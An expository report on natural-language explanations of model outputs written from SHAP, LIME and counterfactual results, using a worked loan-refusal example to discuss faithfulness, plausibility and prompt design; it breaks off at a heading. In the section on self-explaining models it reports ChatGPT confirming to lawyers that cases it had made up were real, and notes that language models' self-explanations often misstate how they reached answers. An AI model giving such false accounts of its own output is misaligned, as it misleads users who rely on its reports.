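# Text explanations of AI model outputs written from numerical and visual explanations

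## The explanations that the text is written from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced its output. Most XAI techniques return numbers or pictures. A text explanation uses one of these results, called the source explanation, to explain the same output in ordinary language. The program that writes the text is called the text generator. Text generators used to be mostly templates with blanks to fill, but are now mostly large language models.

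A bank that refuses a loan might show the applicant a bar chart with one bar for each item in the application, such as the length of the loan. A bar points right if the item raised the model's estimate of the risk of default and left if it lowered the estimate, and the bar's length shows by how much. These amounts are SHAP values, the most widely used numbers of this kind. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, point out that nobody can expect a loan applicant to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means.

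A text can explain the chart in terms the applicant already knows. In an example from Van den Bulck and colleagues, based on loan applications in 1970s Germany, a language model wrote that the requested loan term of 48 months was far longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. It added that a checking account balance of 0 to 200 marks was the second most important factor, and that the credit history had helped. The text covers three of the 17 features the credit model used, puts them in order, and replaces plus and minus signs with "against" and "in favour". SHAP does not compute the comparison with approved applicants; the researchers put the averages into the language model's instructions. The text adds no information about how the credit model works beyond what the SHAP values provide.

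### Black boxes and ways of explaining them

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. One example is the random forest, a common choice for credit data. It combines the outputs of many decision trees, sometimes a thousand, which is too many to keep in mind even though each tree is easy to read. A person can, however, follow a short scorecard that adds up points for income and debts. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

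For a black box, people resort to post-hoc explanation, which examines the model after training without changing it. Some post-hoc techniques only require running the model on inputs and recording the outputs, so they work even when a bank has bought the model from a supplier that keeps its internals secret. Others need access to the model's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input.

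A local explanation accounts for one output, such as one applicant's risk estimate. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance which items in an application matter most across all the bank's customers. The two can differ a good deal, since account balance may matter most overall but hardly matter for one person with an unusually long loan. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs a local explanation, and nearly all the text explanations discussed here are local.

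Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. The bar chart above shows these numbers as bars. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, shows them as colour laid over an image or a passage of text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, coloured the words that influenced a classifier sorting newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of posts outside its training data, but the coloured words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

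A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a lighthouse that an image classifier labelled "missile". Blurring a cloud in the picture changed the label, so the picture with the blurred cloud is the counterfactual. For a loan, the counterfactual might be the same application with a term of 24 months, for which the predicted risk is below the bank's limit. A counterfactual shows a change that would have been enough to alter the output, but not how much each feature contributed to the original output.

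### The Shapley value, worked by hand

SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations". It borrows a rule from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. For a model with d features, forming the set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

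In this formula, S is a group of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula thus gives the average change in the prediction when i is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

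In an invented example, an applicant with between 0 and 200 marks in the bank asks for a 48-month loan. The model behaves as follows.

| What is known about the applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Loan duration only | 0.45 |
| Account balance only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.65 |

The two features can be added in two orders, and SHAP averages over both. If duration comes first, it raises the risk by 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.45, and balance then adds 0.20. If balance comes first, it adds 0.10, and duration then raises the risk by 0.25, from 0.40 to 0.65. The SHAP value of duration is the average of 0.15 and 0.25, or +0.20. For balance, it is the average of 0.20 and 0.10, or +0.15.

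The example can be extended with two features that act independently, meaning that the amount each one moves the prediction does not depend on what else is known. Unknown savings lower the risk by 0.05, and a credit history that the bank's records class as "critical" lowers it by 0.04. These amounts are the features' SHAP values because they are the same in every order. The SHAP values for duration and balance do not change.

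| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | 48 months | +0.20 |
| Account balance | 0 to 200 marks | +0.15 |
| Savings | Unknown | −0.05 |
| Credit history | "Critical" | −0.04 |

Starting from the base value of 0.30, the four numbers add up to a predicted risk of 0.56. The bank refuses loans at 0.50 and above, so it refuses this one. The values add up exactly to the difference between the base value and the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it is a large part of the method's appeal.

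The two negative entries, which look like mistakes, follow a pattern that Van den Bulck and colleagues found in the real German data, where unknown savings and a "critical" history lowered the predicted risk even though both sound unfavourable. A model learns the correlations in its training data, and these may not match what a loan officer would expect.

A text written from this table might read: "The model estimated your risk of default at 56%, above the 50% at which we refuse loans. The 48-month term raised the estimate most, followed by your account balance. Your savings and credit history lowered it slightly." Every statement in this text agrees with the table.

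But the table doesn't show how the two features interact. Alone, duration adds 0.15 to the base risk and balance adds 0.10, whereas together they add 0.35. The extra 0.10 is an interaction, meaning that a long loan raises this model's predicted risk more when the account is nearly empty. The Shapley formula gave half of that 0.10 to each feature, so readers can't recover the interaction from the table. A model with no interaction, in which duration always adds 0.20 and balance always adds 0.15, would produce the same four numbers.

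This matters when a reader asks what the model would have predicted otherwise. Without the balance, the invented model would have predicted a risk of 0.36, because leaving out the balance also removes the interaction. A reader who sees +0.15 for balance would naturally subtract it from 0.56 and conclude that the risk would have been 0.41. The table also doesn't show what the model would predict for a healthier balance.

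*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the Shapley value as dividing every interaction evenly among the features involved. *Shapley Sets* (2023) illustrates the problem this causes with the model X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the features are independent and average zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three features get the same attribution, although changing X₂ or X₃ would move the output twice as much as changing X₁.

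*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by defining SHAP interaction values, which form a larger table with a cell for every pair of features. For the loan, this matrix would show a separate effect of 0.15 for duration, 0.10 for balance, and 0.05 in each of the two cells where they meet. A text generator could describe the interaction if it received this matrix. In the set-up of Van den Bulck and colleagues, it receives only the ordinary list, which does not show that the interaction exists.

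### LIME, and why methods disagree

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", gets its attributions from a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues make many copies of the input, each with some parts removed or altered, and run the black box on all of them. They then fit the simple model, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms, to the black box's outputs, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For the loan applicant, this would mean thousands of slightly different applications and a small formula that reproduces the model's risk estimates for people much like the applicant. The formula can be wrong about everyone else, and even about similar people if the model is too nonlinear around this applicant for a simple sum to fit. Lundberg and Lee showed that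 LIME's usual way of weighting the copies is a rule of thumb whose results need not add up to the prediction, and that a specific alternative makes the same procedure return Shapley values.

SHAP explanations also depend on how they are computed. The formula needs v(S), the output when some features are unknown, but most models can't run with missing values. These can be filled in with values taken at random from other applicants, or only with values that fit what is already known. The two methods give different answers if, for example, people who ask for long loans also tend to ask for large ones. The input used for comparison matters too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Compared with a reference input of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. If the reference is (1, 0), a standard technique called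 Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second feature, because it is the only one that changed. Both answers are valid, since each explains the prediction relative to a different reference input.

The practical effect is large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. They conclude that every feature-attribution method depends on assumptions, and that anyone who reports a heatmap or a ranking should report those assumptions too. A sentence like "the most important factor was the length of your loan" surely needs the same disclosure, because a different method, or the same method with a different reference, might have put another factor first.

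### Where text belongs among the forms of explanation

Surveys of the field include text explanations, though they fit rather awkwardly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) sorts post-hoc techniques into six classes: text explanations, visual explanations, local explanations, explanations by example, explanations by simplification, and feature relevance. The text class covers techniques that learn to generate text that helps explain a model's results. It also includes "every method generating symbols that represent the functioning of the model", so it is much broader than sentences written for a loan applicant.

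This list mixes content with presentation. The sample text above is a text explanation in form, but its content is feature relevance, and it is also local. Listing text beside feature relevance makes it look like an alternative to SHAP, even though the sample text presents SHAP's output in words.

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) treat what to explain as one design decision and how to deliver the explanation as a later one. They distinguish four forms of delivery.

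| Form | Examples in Dhar and colleagues | The loan refusal in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | SHAP values, LIME values, confidence scores | The table of four SHAP values |
| Visual | Heatmaps, plots, dashboards | The bar chart |
| Textual | Natural-language rationales, summaries, rules | The three-sentence account |
| Interactive | What-if tools | A page where the applicant shortens the loan and watches the risk change |

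One result can take several of these forms. Dhar and colleagues mention that SHAP values can be presented as bar charts, tables or verbal summaries, and note that visual explanations often start out as numerical ones. Their textual category is broader than the subject of this report because it includes a language model's written reasoning about its own answer, which isn't written from a table or heatmap.

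Researchers long gave textual explanations little attention. In *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations*, Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 70 papers published between 2006 and 2021 and found that only a handful had considered natural-language explanations for end users or built a method to produce them. They call presentation to the end user the "last mile" of an explanation system.

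### Two kinds of faithfulness, and plausibility

A text written from another explanation can be right or wrong in more than one way. It is faithful to the source if it agrees with the source explanation, which anyone who has the table can check. Martens and colleagues print a text that GPT-4 wrote about a refused applicant next to the data it was given. The data list the applicant's housing as "rent", but GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in their own house. In the running example, a sentence that attributed the refusal to the "critical" credit history would fail the same kind of check, because the table lists −0.04 for that feature.

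Faithfulness to the model means that an explanation matches how the model actually computes its output. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe a black box's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

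Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine several such tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of them are easy to try on the loan, taking duration and balance as the stated reasons. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction falls when only the stated reasons are kept. Here the prediction rises from 0.56 to 0.65, so the reasons are sufficient. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when the stated reasons are removed. Here it falls by 0.35, to 0.21, so the model did depend on them.

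The tests agree in this case, but they can disagree. If an application listed both monthly wage and yearly income, keeping only the wage might hardly change the prediction, so the wage would look like an excellent explanation. But the prediction might also hardly change if only the wage were removed, because yearly income carries the same information, and the wage would then look irrelevant. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

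A text can be faithful to the SHAP table without being faithful to the model, or the reverse. Every statement in the sample text matches the table, but the text leaves out the interaction and so suggests that duration and balance are separate influences. The sentence "your long loan counted for more because your balance was low" would be true of the invented model, but a check against the table would have to reject it because nothing in the table supports it.

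A third property, plausibility, is how reasonable an explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In the running example, "Your critical credit history counted against you" is false but sounds more reasonable than the truth. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Their example is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to sound like those explanations, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to what the model being explained did.

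## Why the text cannot serve as an explanation by itself

A text generator works only from its prompt and what it learned in training. For the refused loan, the prompt holds the applicant's data, the predicted risk of 56% and the table of SHAP values. Only the table shows how the prediction depends on the application. Any claim in the text about the credit model that does not follow from the table must come from general knowledge about loans or from guesswork.

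That would be fine if the text only had to sound sensible, but an explanation has to tell the reader something about the model. Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, define such a text as one that conveys how the components of an input influence a model's prediction, along with context for the user. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn the requirement into a test. Take the set F of all models that the bank might be using. Once the applicant x₀ learns the prediction, only the models that make the same prediction for this application remain. Once the applicant sees the explanation, only the models that would also have produced the same explanation remain:

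$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

Here f is the model the bank uses, and E(g, x₀) is the explanation of model g for this applicant. If the two sets are the same, the explanation adds no information beyond the prediction.

If two credit models produce the same prediction and the same SHAP table for an applicant, the text generator receives the same prompt for both. It will therefore write the same text for both or, since language models choose words partly at random, draw from the same range of texts. So readers can't use the text to distinguish models that have the same prediction and table. They can usually distinguish fewer models from the text than from the table, because the text leaves out some of the numbers.

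The table leaves out the interaction between duration and balance. The sentence "your long loan mattered because your balance was low" is true of the invented model but false of a model without the interaction, and both models can produce the same table. A generator given only the table would be equally likely to write the sentence for either model, so the applicant has no reason to believe it.

The text can still include reasonable general knowledge, such as "a lot can go wrong in four years" for a long loan. Presenting this as the model's reason is misleading, however, because credit models can depart from common sense. In the German model, for example, a "critical" history counted in the applicant's favour.

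### Two places where errors enter

The text is two steps away from the model. An explanation technique first turns the model's behaviour into a source explanation, and the generator then turns that explanation into sentences. Either step can introduce errors even when the other is done correctly.

Suppose the bank's software estimates the SHAP values from too small a sample and returns +0.12 for duration and +0.23 for balance. The exact values are +0.20 and +0.15, so the table has the two features in the wrong order.

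| | The table correctly puts duration first | The table wrongly puts balance first |
|---|---|---|
| The text agrees with the table | "Duration mattered most": right | "Balance mattered most": wrong about the model, but faithful to the source |
| The text contradicts the table | "Balance mattered most": wrong, and a check against the table catches it | "Duration mattered most": right by luck, and a check against the table rejects it |

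The top right cell is the worrying one. The text is wrong about the model, but it restates its source perfectly, so it would score perfectly on any accuracy measure that compares it with the table.

Putting such a table into words can also make readers less likely to question it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* that a language model can turn noisy results into a coherent account that sounds authoritative. A reader might wonder how the decimals in a table were produced, but a sentence like "Your account balance was the main reason" doesn't prompt that question.

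### How far the source can be trusted

Even a good restatement is only as reliable as its source, and post-hoc attributions have well-known weaknesses. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) sorts many of these weaknesses by the kind of contradiction the user sees.

Explanations can be unstable. Two people with nearly identical applications and the same outcome can get quite different explanations. Some methods rely on random samples, so even the same application gets a different explanation on a second run. The model itself may also behave very differently for the two applicants, in which case faithful explanations should differ. An applicant who compares letters with a neighbour can't tell whether the difference comes from the method or the model.

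Explanations can also mislead when features are correlated. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that an explanation can make a model seem to depend on race when it actually depends on age, because the two correlate.

Suppressor variables are statistically unrelated to the outcome but still help the model predict it. Suppose wages arrive on the first of the month, so a balance recorded early in the month looks better than one recorded late. The date has nothing to do with default, but a good model would use it to correct the balance. SHAP could then give the date a sizeable value. "The date of your application counted against you" would be true of the model, but nearly every reader would misunderstand it.

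Different methods, and different settings of the same method, can also produce conflicting explanations of the same output. Bove and colleagues point out that this leaves room for abuse when the bank and the applicant want different things, because the bank can try several explanations and send the most convenient one. A text written faithfully from that explanation would give the applicant no sign that there were others.

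Günther and colleagues prove that many explanations are uninformative about complex models. They count an explanation as informative only if it rules out enough models to leave a less complex set, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly the ability of a set of functions to fit random labels. SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unrestricted depth, as do gradients and counterfactuals for differentiable functions. Intuitively, a sufficiently flexible model can do almost anything on slightly different inputs without changing the explanation for the original input.

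Günther and colleagues conclude from this that local explanations of deep networks and large random forests give no tangible information about the decision function. That seems too strong for what the applicant gets, because the SHAP table does rule out every model in which duration has a value other than +0.20 for this application. But without further assumptions, it rules out nothing about how the bank treats anyone else, which an auditor would care about a great deal. They also show that SHAP becomes informative if the bank can vouch that its tree is shallow, and that gradients become informative if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the applicant. A text that generalises to "people like you" needs a guarantee of this sort.

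### The case against post-hoc explanation, and a defence

In a position paper, Afroogh and colleagues argue for abandoning attempts to explain black-box models to end users. An explanation that captures what a complex model computes is too complicated for most people to follow, while one simple enough to follow does not represent the model adequately. If a simple explanation were completely faithful, they argue, the model would not have been a black box. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs, much as doctors relied on trials of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works. They accept that explanation tools help developers find bugs, but they oppose using post-hoc explanations to earn users' trust.

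An explanation can be incomplete without being false, so the dilemma is weaker than it looks. "With a 24-month term, the model would have predicted a risk below our limit" leaves out nearly everything about the credit model, but it is easy to understand, and the bank can check it by running the model once. Kim and colleagues call methods that produce such statements "inherently faithful" and acknowledge that they often convey less than SHAP does.

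*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) offers a similarly modest defence of post-hoc explanation from the philosophy of science. It separates three things that a scientist may want to know. Reliability shows that a model predicts a phenomenon's outcomes, and a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on to predict them. Neither shows whether the model reaches those outcomes in the way the phenomenon does. On this view, post-hoc explanation is useful, but for less than its users often assume. Shanklin and colleagues likewise first ask what claim about the model an explanation contains, and then which comparisons are relevant to that claim.

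None of this makes an unstable attribution reliable or justifies a text that claims more than its source. It does suggest that much depends on the wording. A bank can defend the claim "Your balance raised the estimate by 15 points in this calculation", but "Your balance is why we refused you" claims much more.

### Fluent texts with no source at all

If the dependence argument is right, a language model given no source explanation should still write something that reads like an explanation, because its fluency comes from training. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that happens to test this.

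Four models, trained on weekly electricity totals from one house near Paris, forecast the next week's consumption. Three were machine-learning models: XGBoost (a collection of decision trees built one after another), a random forest and a small neural network. The fourth was SARIMAX, a classical statistical model with coefficients that a person can read. For three chosen weeks, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1) wrote explanations of the forecasts under eight prompting strategies. The prompts contained SHAP values, LIME values or neither.

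Every prompt described the data, gave the forecast and the model's average error, and asked for a text to help a lay user understand why the model made that forecast. The researchers used SARIMAX only in the condition without SHAP or LIME and left out two prompting strategies for DeepSeek-R1, so there were 660 texts in all. Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each text from 1 to 5 on four criteria. These are the average scores for the three machine-learning models.

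| Source in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts is statistically significant, and it's small. The presence and type of source account for about 2% of the variation in that score, while the choice of language model accounts for about 50%. The effect also differs somewhat between language models. With SHAP values, GPT-4o's score for relevance to experts rose from 3.79 to 4.13, and DeepSeek-R1's score for relevance to lay users rose from 4.61 to 4.84. Llama-3 showed no significant gain on either score.

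The judges' scores can't distinguish an explanation from a well-informed guess, so they don't show whether SHAP and LIME are worth computing. For the texts without a source, the prompt asked why the model had made its forecast but contained no attributions that could answer the question. The language models answered anyway, and the judges playing lay users found the answers just as relevant. Even the accuracy score can't make the distinction, because a text with no source has very little to contradict, and the instructions told the judges not to penalise a text for missing information that the prompt had never supplied.

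The result for SARIMAX supports the same conclusion. Its prompts included the full summary of the fitted model, including its coefficients, and so gave far more detail about how the model works than the other prompts without SHAP or LIME. Yet its texts got the lowest average score in that condition, 4.10, against 4.39 for XGBoost. The low score is more surprising because SARIMAX forecast better than the random forest and the neural network by the study's main measure of fit. Lukassen and colleagues guess that language models' training data contains more discussion of feature importance than of statistical coefficients, or that coefficients are harder to explain in everyday words.

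Elaborate prompting helped little. A plain instruction scored 4.35 on average. Writing seven drafts and merging them scored 4.44 but used about seven times as many tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). Asking for step-by-step thinking lowered the score to 4.17, and to 4.01 when the prompt also included worked examples.

The study's most important limitation is that nobody tested whether the texts accurately described the forecasting models. The study also covers only one house and three weeks, in a domain where general knowledge, such as that heating costs more in winter, already explains a lot. No people read the texts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the highest-scoring texts and was also one of the two judges. Averaging its scores with GPT-4's reduces any bias towards its own texts but does not remove it.

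Kim and colleagues ran such a test in a different setting. They trained three agents to play Crafter, an open-world game, with different rewards: one agent sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A language model then explained the agents' choices. To test an explanation, a second language model used it to make five predictions about what the agent would do if the situation changed, and the researchers ran the agent to check them. When the explaining model had no access to explanation tools, it scored 0.99 for fluency, 0.98 for relevance to the question and 0.14 for faithfulness.

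The results were different for three familiar datasets, on diabetes, reoffending and German credit. There the language model without tools scored 0.74, the best of all the methods, where guessing would score about 0.5. It could often work out what a credit model does from general knowledge about credit. So the researchers removed each model's most important feature, which was the loan amount for the credit data, and retrained the model. The average score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text. The score for diabetes rose, however, so Kim and colleagues treat the test only as a diagnostic. Still, the lower average fits the argument that general knowledge gives good answers when a model behaves as people expect, which is when they least need an explanation.

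### When the generator has more than a table

The argument so far assumes a complicated model and a generator that sees only a summary of one prediction. Both assumptions can fail.

A bank's whole model might be a single rule: refuse any loan longer than 36 months if the account holds less than 200 marks, and approve all others. A reader can apply this rule to any applicant, including ones the bank has never seen, and there is no attribution step that could introduce errors. Text stating the rule therefore does serve as an explanation. But someone must first put the rule into the prompt, and the wording must be exact. "We tend to refuse long loans to people with low balances" sounds like the same rule but omits both thresholds.

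A generator can also have access to the model itself. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that takes questions in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into a small programming language with commands to select a group of people, change a feature, make predictions, find counterfactuals or measure interactions. The system runs the commands and puts the results into its reply. When a user asked what would happen if the body mass index of patients over thirty rose by ten, the system changed the data and ran the model again. The share predicted to have diabetes rose from 53.2% to 69.9%.

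This changes what the loan text can include. An applicant could ask whether the loan's long duration counted for more because of the low balance, and the system could measure the interaction. For the invented model, it could find that duration adds 0.25 when the balance is known and only 0.15 when it isn't. That result is a new source explanation, and it supports the sentence that the table couldn't. The text still depends on a source explanation, but the generator can now obtain the one it needs by querying the system.

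It also creates a new way to fail, because the system may answer a different question from the one the user asked. On questions about the German credit data, the best translator that Slack and colleagues tried produced exactly the right commands 63.5% of the time, and 44.6% of the time when the question's structure was missing from its training examples. Today's language models would probably do better, but a mistranslated question is hard to notice because the answer can still be true of the model.

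Kim and colleagues' system drafts an explanation, splits it into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and running the model being explained. For example, if a feature drove the decision as claimed, removing it should change the decision. In Crafter, these tests raised faithfulness from 0.17 to 0.46. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without new queries reached only 0.18, as one would expect, because rereading adds no information about the model being explained. Testing uses more than twice as many tokens, and the bank would have to give the system access to its credit model.

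### Models that explain themselves

Some systems produce the answer and the text together, with no separate source explanation. Hendricks and colleagues built an early example in 2016. It named the species of a bird in a photograph and wrote a sentence justifying the answer by visible features, such as the colour of the beak. They trained the text generator on people's descriptions of birds and rewarded it for mentioning features that distinguish the species. This training produces convincing sentences, but the descriptions contain no information about what the classifier relied on. A sentence could mention a red eye because the species usually has one, even if the classifier did not use that feature.

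Large language models will now explain almost any answer on request. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the chatbot runs again and predicts more text. Sarkar argues that if this second run has no access to the weights and activations behind the first answer, the new text cannot reflect them. One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were.

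Unlike a language model that explains a bank's credit model, one that explains its own answer might have access to some trace of the computation behind that answer, because the same network produced both the answer and the explanation. The findings Sarkar cites on whether it uses that trace are mostly negative, though one 2023 study found that language models could list the words that influenced their answers about as well as LIME could. Nejadgholi and colleagues later wrote that texts produced by prompting tend to favour plausibility over faithfulness, and Afroogh and colleagues cited evidence that even the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out often fails to capture how it reached its answer.

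So a self-explanation may be correct, but how convincing it sounds is no evidence either way. Sarkar still thinks such texts can be useful if nobody mistakes them for accounts of how the model produced its output. Someone who asks a language model for a spreadsheet formula mostly wants to know what the formula does, and can check the text against the formula. If a bank let a language model both decide on the loan and write the letter, the applicant would have nothing similar to check the letter against. The bank could still test the letter by changing the term to 24 months and running the model again.

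## Writing text from tables of numbers

Programs wrote text from tables of numbers long before large language models existed, and weather services were already using them to produce forecasts in the 1990s. A rule-based program has to choose which facts to mention, put them in order, choose words for them and build sentences. For the refused loan, the rules might leave out any feature that moved the estimate by less than two percentage points, start with the largest effect, and use "raised" for a plus sign and "lowered" for a minus sign.

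### Templates

A template is the simplest way to apply such rules. In this invented template for the loan table, the program repeats the second sentence for each feature.

> The model estimated your risk of default at {risk}, {above/below} the {limit} at which we refuse loans. {Feature} ({value}) {raised/lowered} the estimate by {size} percentage points.

For the applicant, it produces this text:

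> The model estimated your risk of default at 56%, above the 50% at which we refuse loans. Loan duration (48 months) raised the estimate by 20 percentage points, and account balance (0 to 200 marks) raised it by 15. Savings (unknown) lowered it by 5 points, and credit history ("critical") lowered it by 4.

The program copies the numbers from the table and uses their signs to choose the verbs, so the text always agrees with the table unless the program has a bug. The same table always gives the same letter, and the bank's lawyers can approve the wording once for every applicant. A language model may write text that contradicts the table, or different letters from the same table, so one approval of its wording may not cover every applicant.

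But a template contains only what its writer thought of. This one has no blank for a comparison, so its output can't show that 48 months is unusually long. It also has no sentence to reassure the applicant that a "critical" history really did count in their favour. A programmer could add both, but each addition needs its own rule, and a bank with 17 features and several kinds of loan would soon need a great many.

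A badly worded template also misleads every reader in the same way. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, quote an example from TalkToModel, a system built by Slack and colleagues that answers questions using templates. The text explains why a model rated a 22-year-old tenant a good credit risk. The SHAP values were +0.13 for the amount requested, −0.12 for age, −0.04 for housing, −0.03 for duration and −0.03 for sex. According to the text, the amount had "a positive influence on the prediction" and age a negative one. The amount almost certainly counted against the applicant, because the five values add up to −0.09, which fits a good rating only if positive values push towards bad credit. Most readers would conclude that the amount helped, because the template restated the signs correctly but didn't explain what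 they meant.

Researchers began using language models as a more flexible way to write text from tables of numbers. *How good is my story?* (2024) recounts that researchers at first wanted a strict summary of the numbers, which small models such as T5 and BART could learn to write through extra training on examples. Large models can write one from instructions alone, so most recent work is about what to put in the prompt.

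### From the prediction to the prompt

In a typical system, the model being explained makes its prediction, and SHAP or a similar method produces the attributions. A program then selects the features with the largest attributions, positive or negative, and puts them in a prompt with some background. A language model writes the text from that prompt.

The selection step can change what a reader concludes about the applicant's risk. If the bank kept only the top two features, the text would mention the 20 points for duration and the 15 for balance but leave out both features that helped the applicant. A reader who added those 35 points to the base value of 30% would expect a risk of 65% rather than 56%.

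*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) writes each selected feature into the prompt as its name, value and SHAP value. A separate line explains this format, so the same system can handle other kinds of explanation.

| Part of the prompt | In the loan example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | "Critical" is a category in the bank's records | The language model guesses what a name or code means |
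| Meaning of the attribution | A plus sign means a higher risk of default | The text reverses the direction of an effect |
| Feature values | 48 months | The text can say that duration mattered, but not what the duration was |
| Comparison group | Approved applicants averaged 18 months | Words such as "long" and "low" have no basis |
| Ranked attributions | Duration +0.20, balance +0.15 | The text gives reasons from general knowledge |
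| Task and style limits | At most five sentences, for a lay reader | The text is long and reads like a technical report |

In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) found that ChatGPT often wrote inaccurate or misleading summaries when given little besides SHAP output. It sometimes confused E[f(X)], the model's average output, with f(x), the model's output for the person in question. In the loan example, this would mean mixing up 30% and 56%. Datasets also store categories as numbers, such as 0 and 1 for sex, and a language model can't reliably tell which number stands for which category.

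Language models also often get the direction of the attributions wrong. Cedro and Martens also had GPT-4.1 write about the 22-year-old tenant with several prompts. One text wrongly claimed that the applicant's age had raised the risk. Another got age right but claimed that renting and the loan's duration had raised the risk, although both had negative SHAP values. A third suggested that the large amount requested "may signal confidence in repayment ability". All of them read well, and a reader without the SHAP values couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

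A prompt for the refused loan that includes every part might look like this:

> You are writing to a loan applicant with no technical training. A model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the bank refuses loans at 50% or above. This applicant's estimate is 56%. Here are each feature's name, value and SHAP value, which is the amount by which the feature raised (+) or lowered (−) the estimate from a starting point of 30%: (Loan duration, 48 months, +0.20), (Account balance, 0 to 200 marks, +0.15), (Savings, unknown, −0.05), (Credit history, "critical", −0.04). "Critical" is a category in the bank's records. Approved applicants asked for 18-month loans on average. In at most five sentences, explain what raised and lowered the estimate, starting with the largest effect. Use only the information above, and do not guess why a feature had its effect.

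A language model might reply:

> The model estimated your risk of default at 56%, and we refuse loans at 50% or more. The 48-month term you asked for raised the estimate most. Approved applicants asked for 18 months on average. The low balance in your account, between 0 and 200 marks, also raised the estimate. Your savings and credit history lowered it a little, but not below 50%.

This is easier to read than the template's output, and everything in it comes from the prompt except the word "low". The prompt gives an average for duration but none for balances, so "low" comes from the language model's general knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the information supplied. The addition is harmless here, but language models also make harmful additions in the same way.

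### XAIstories and its surveys

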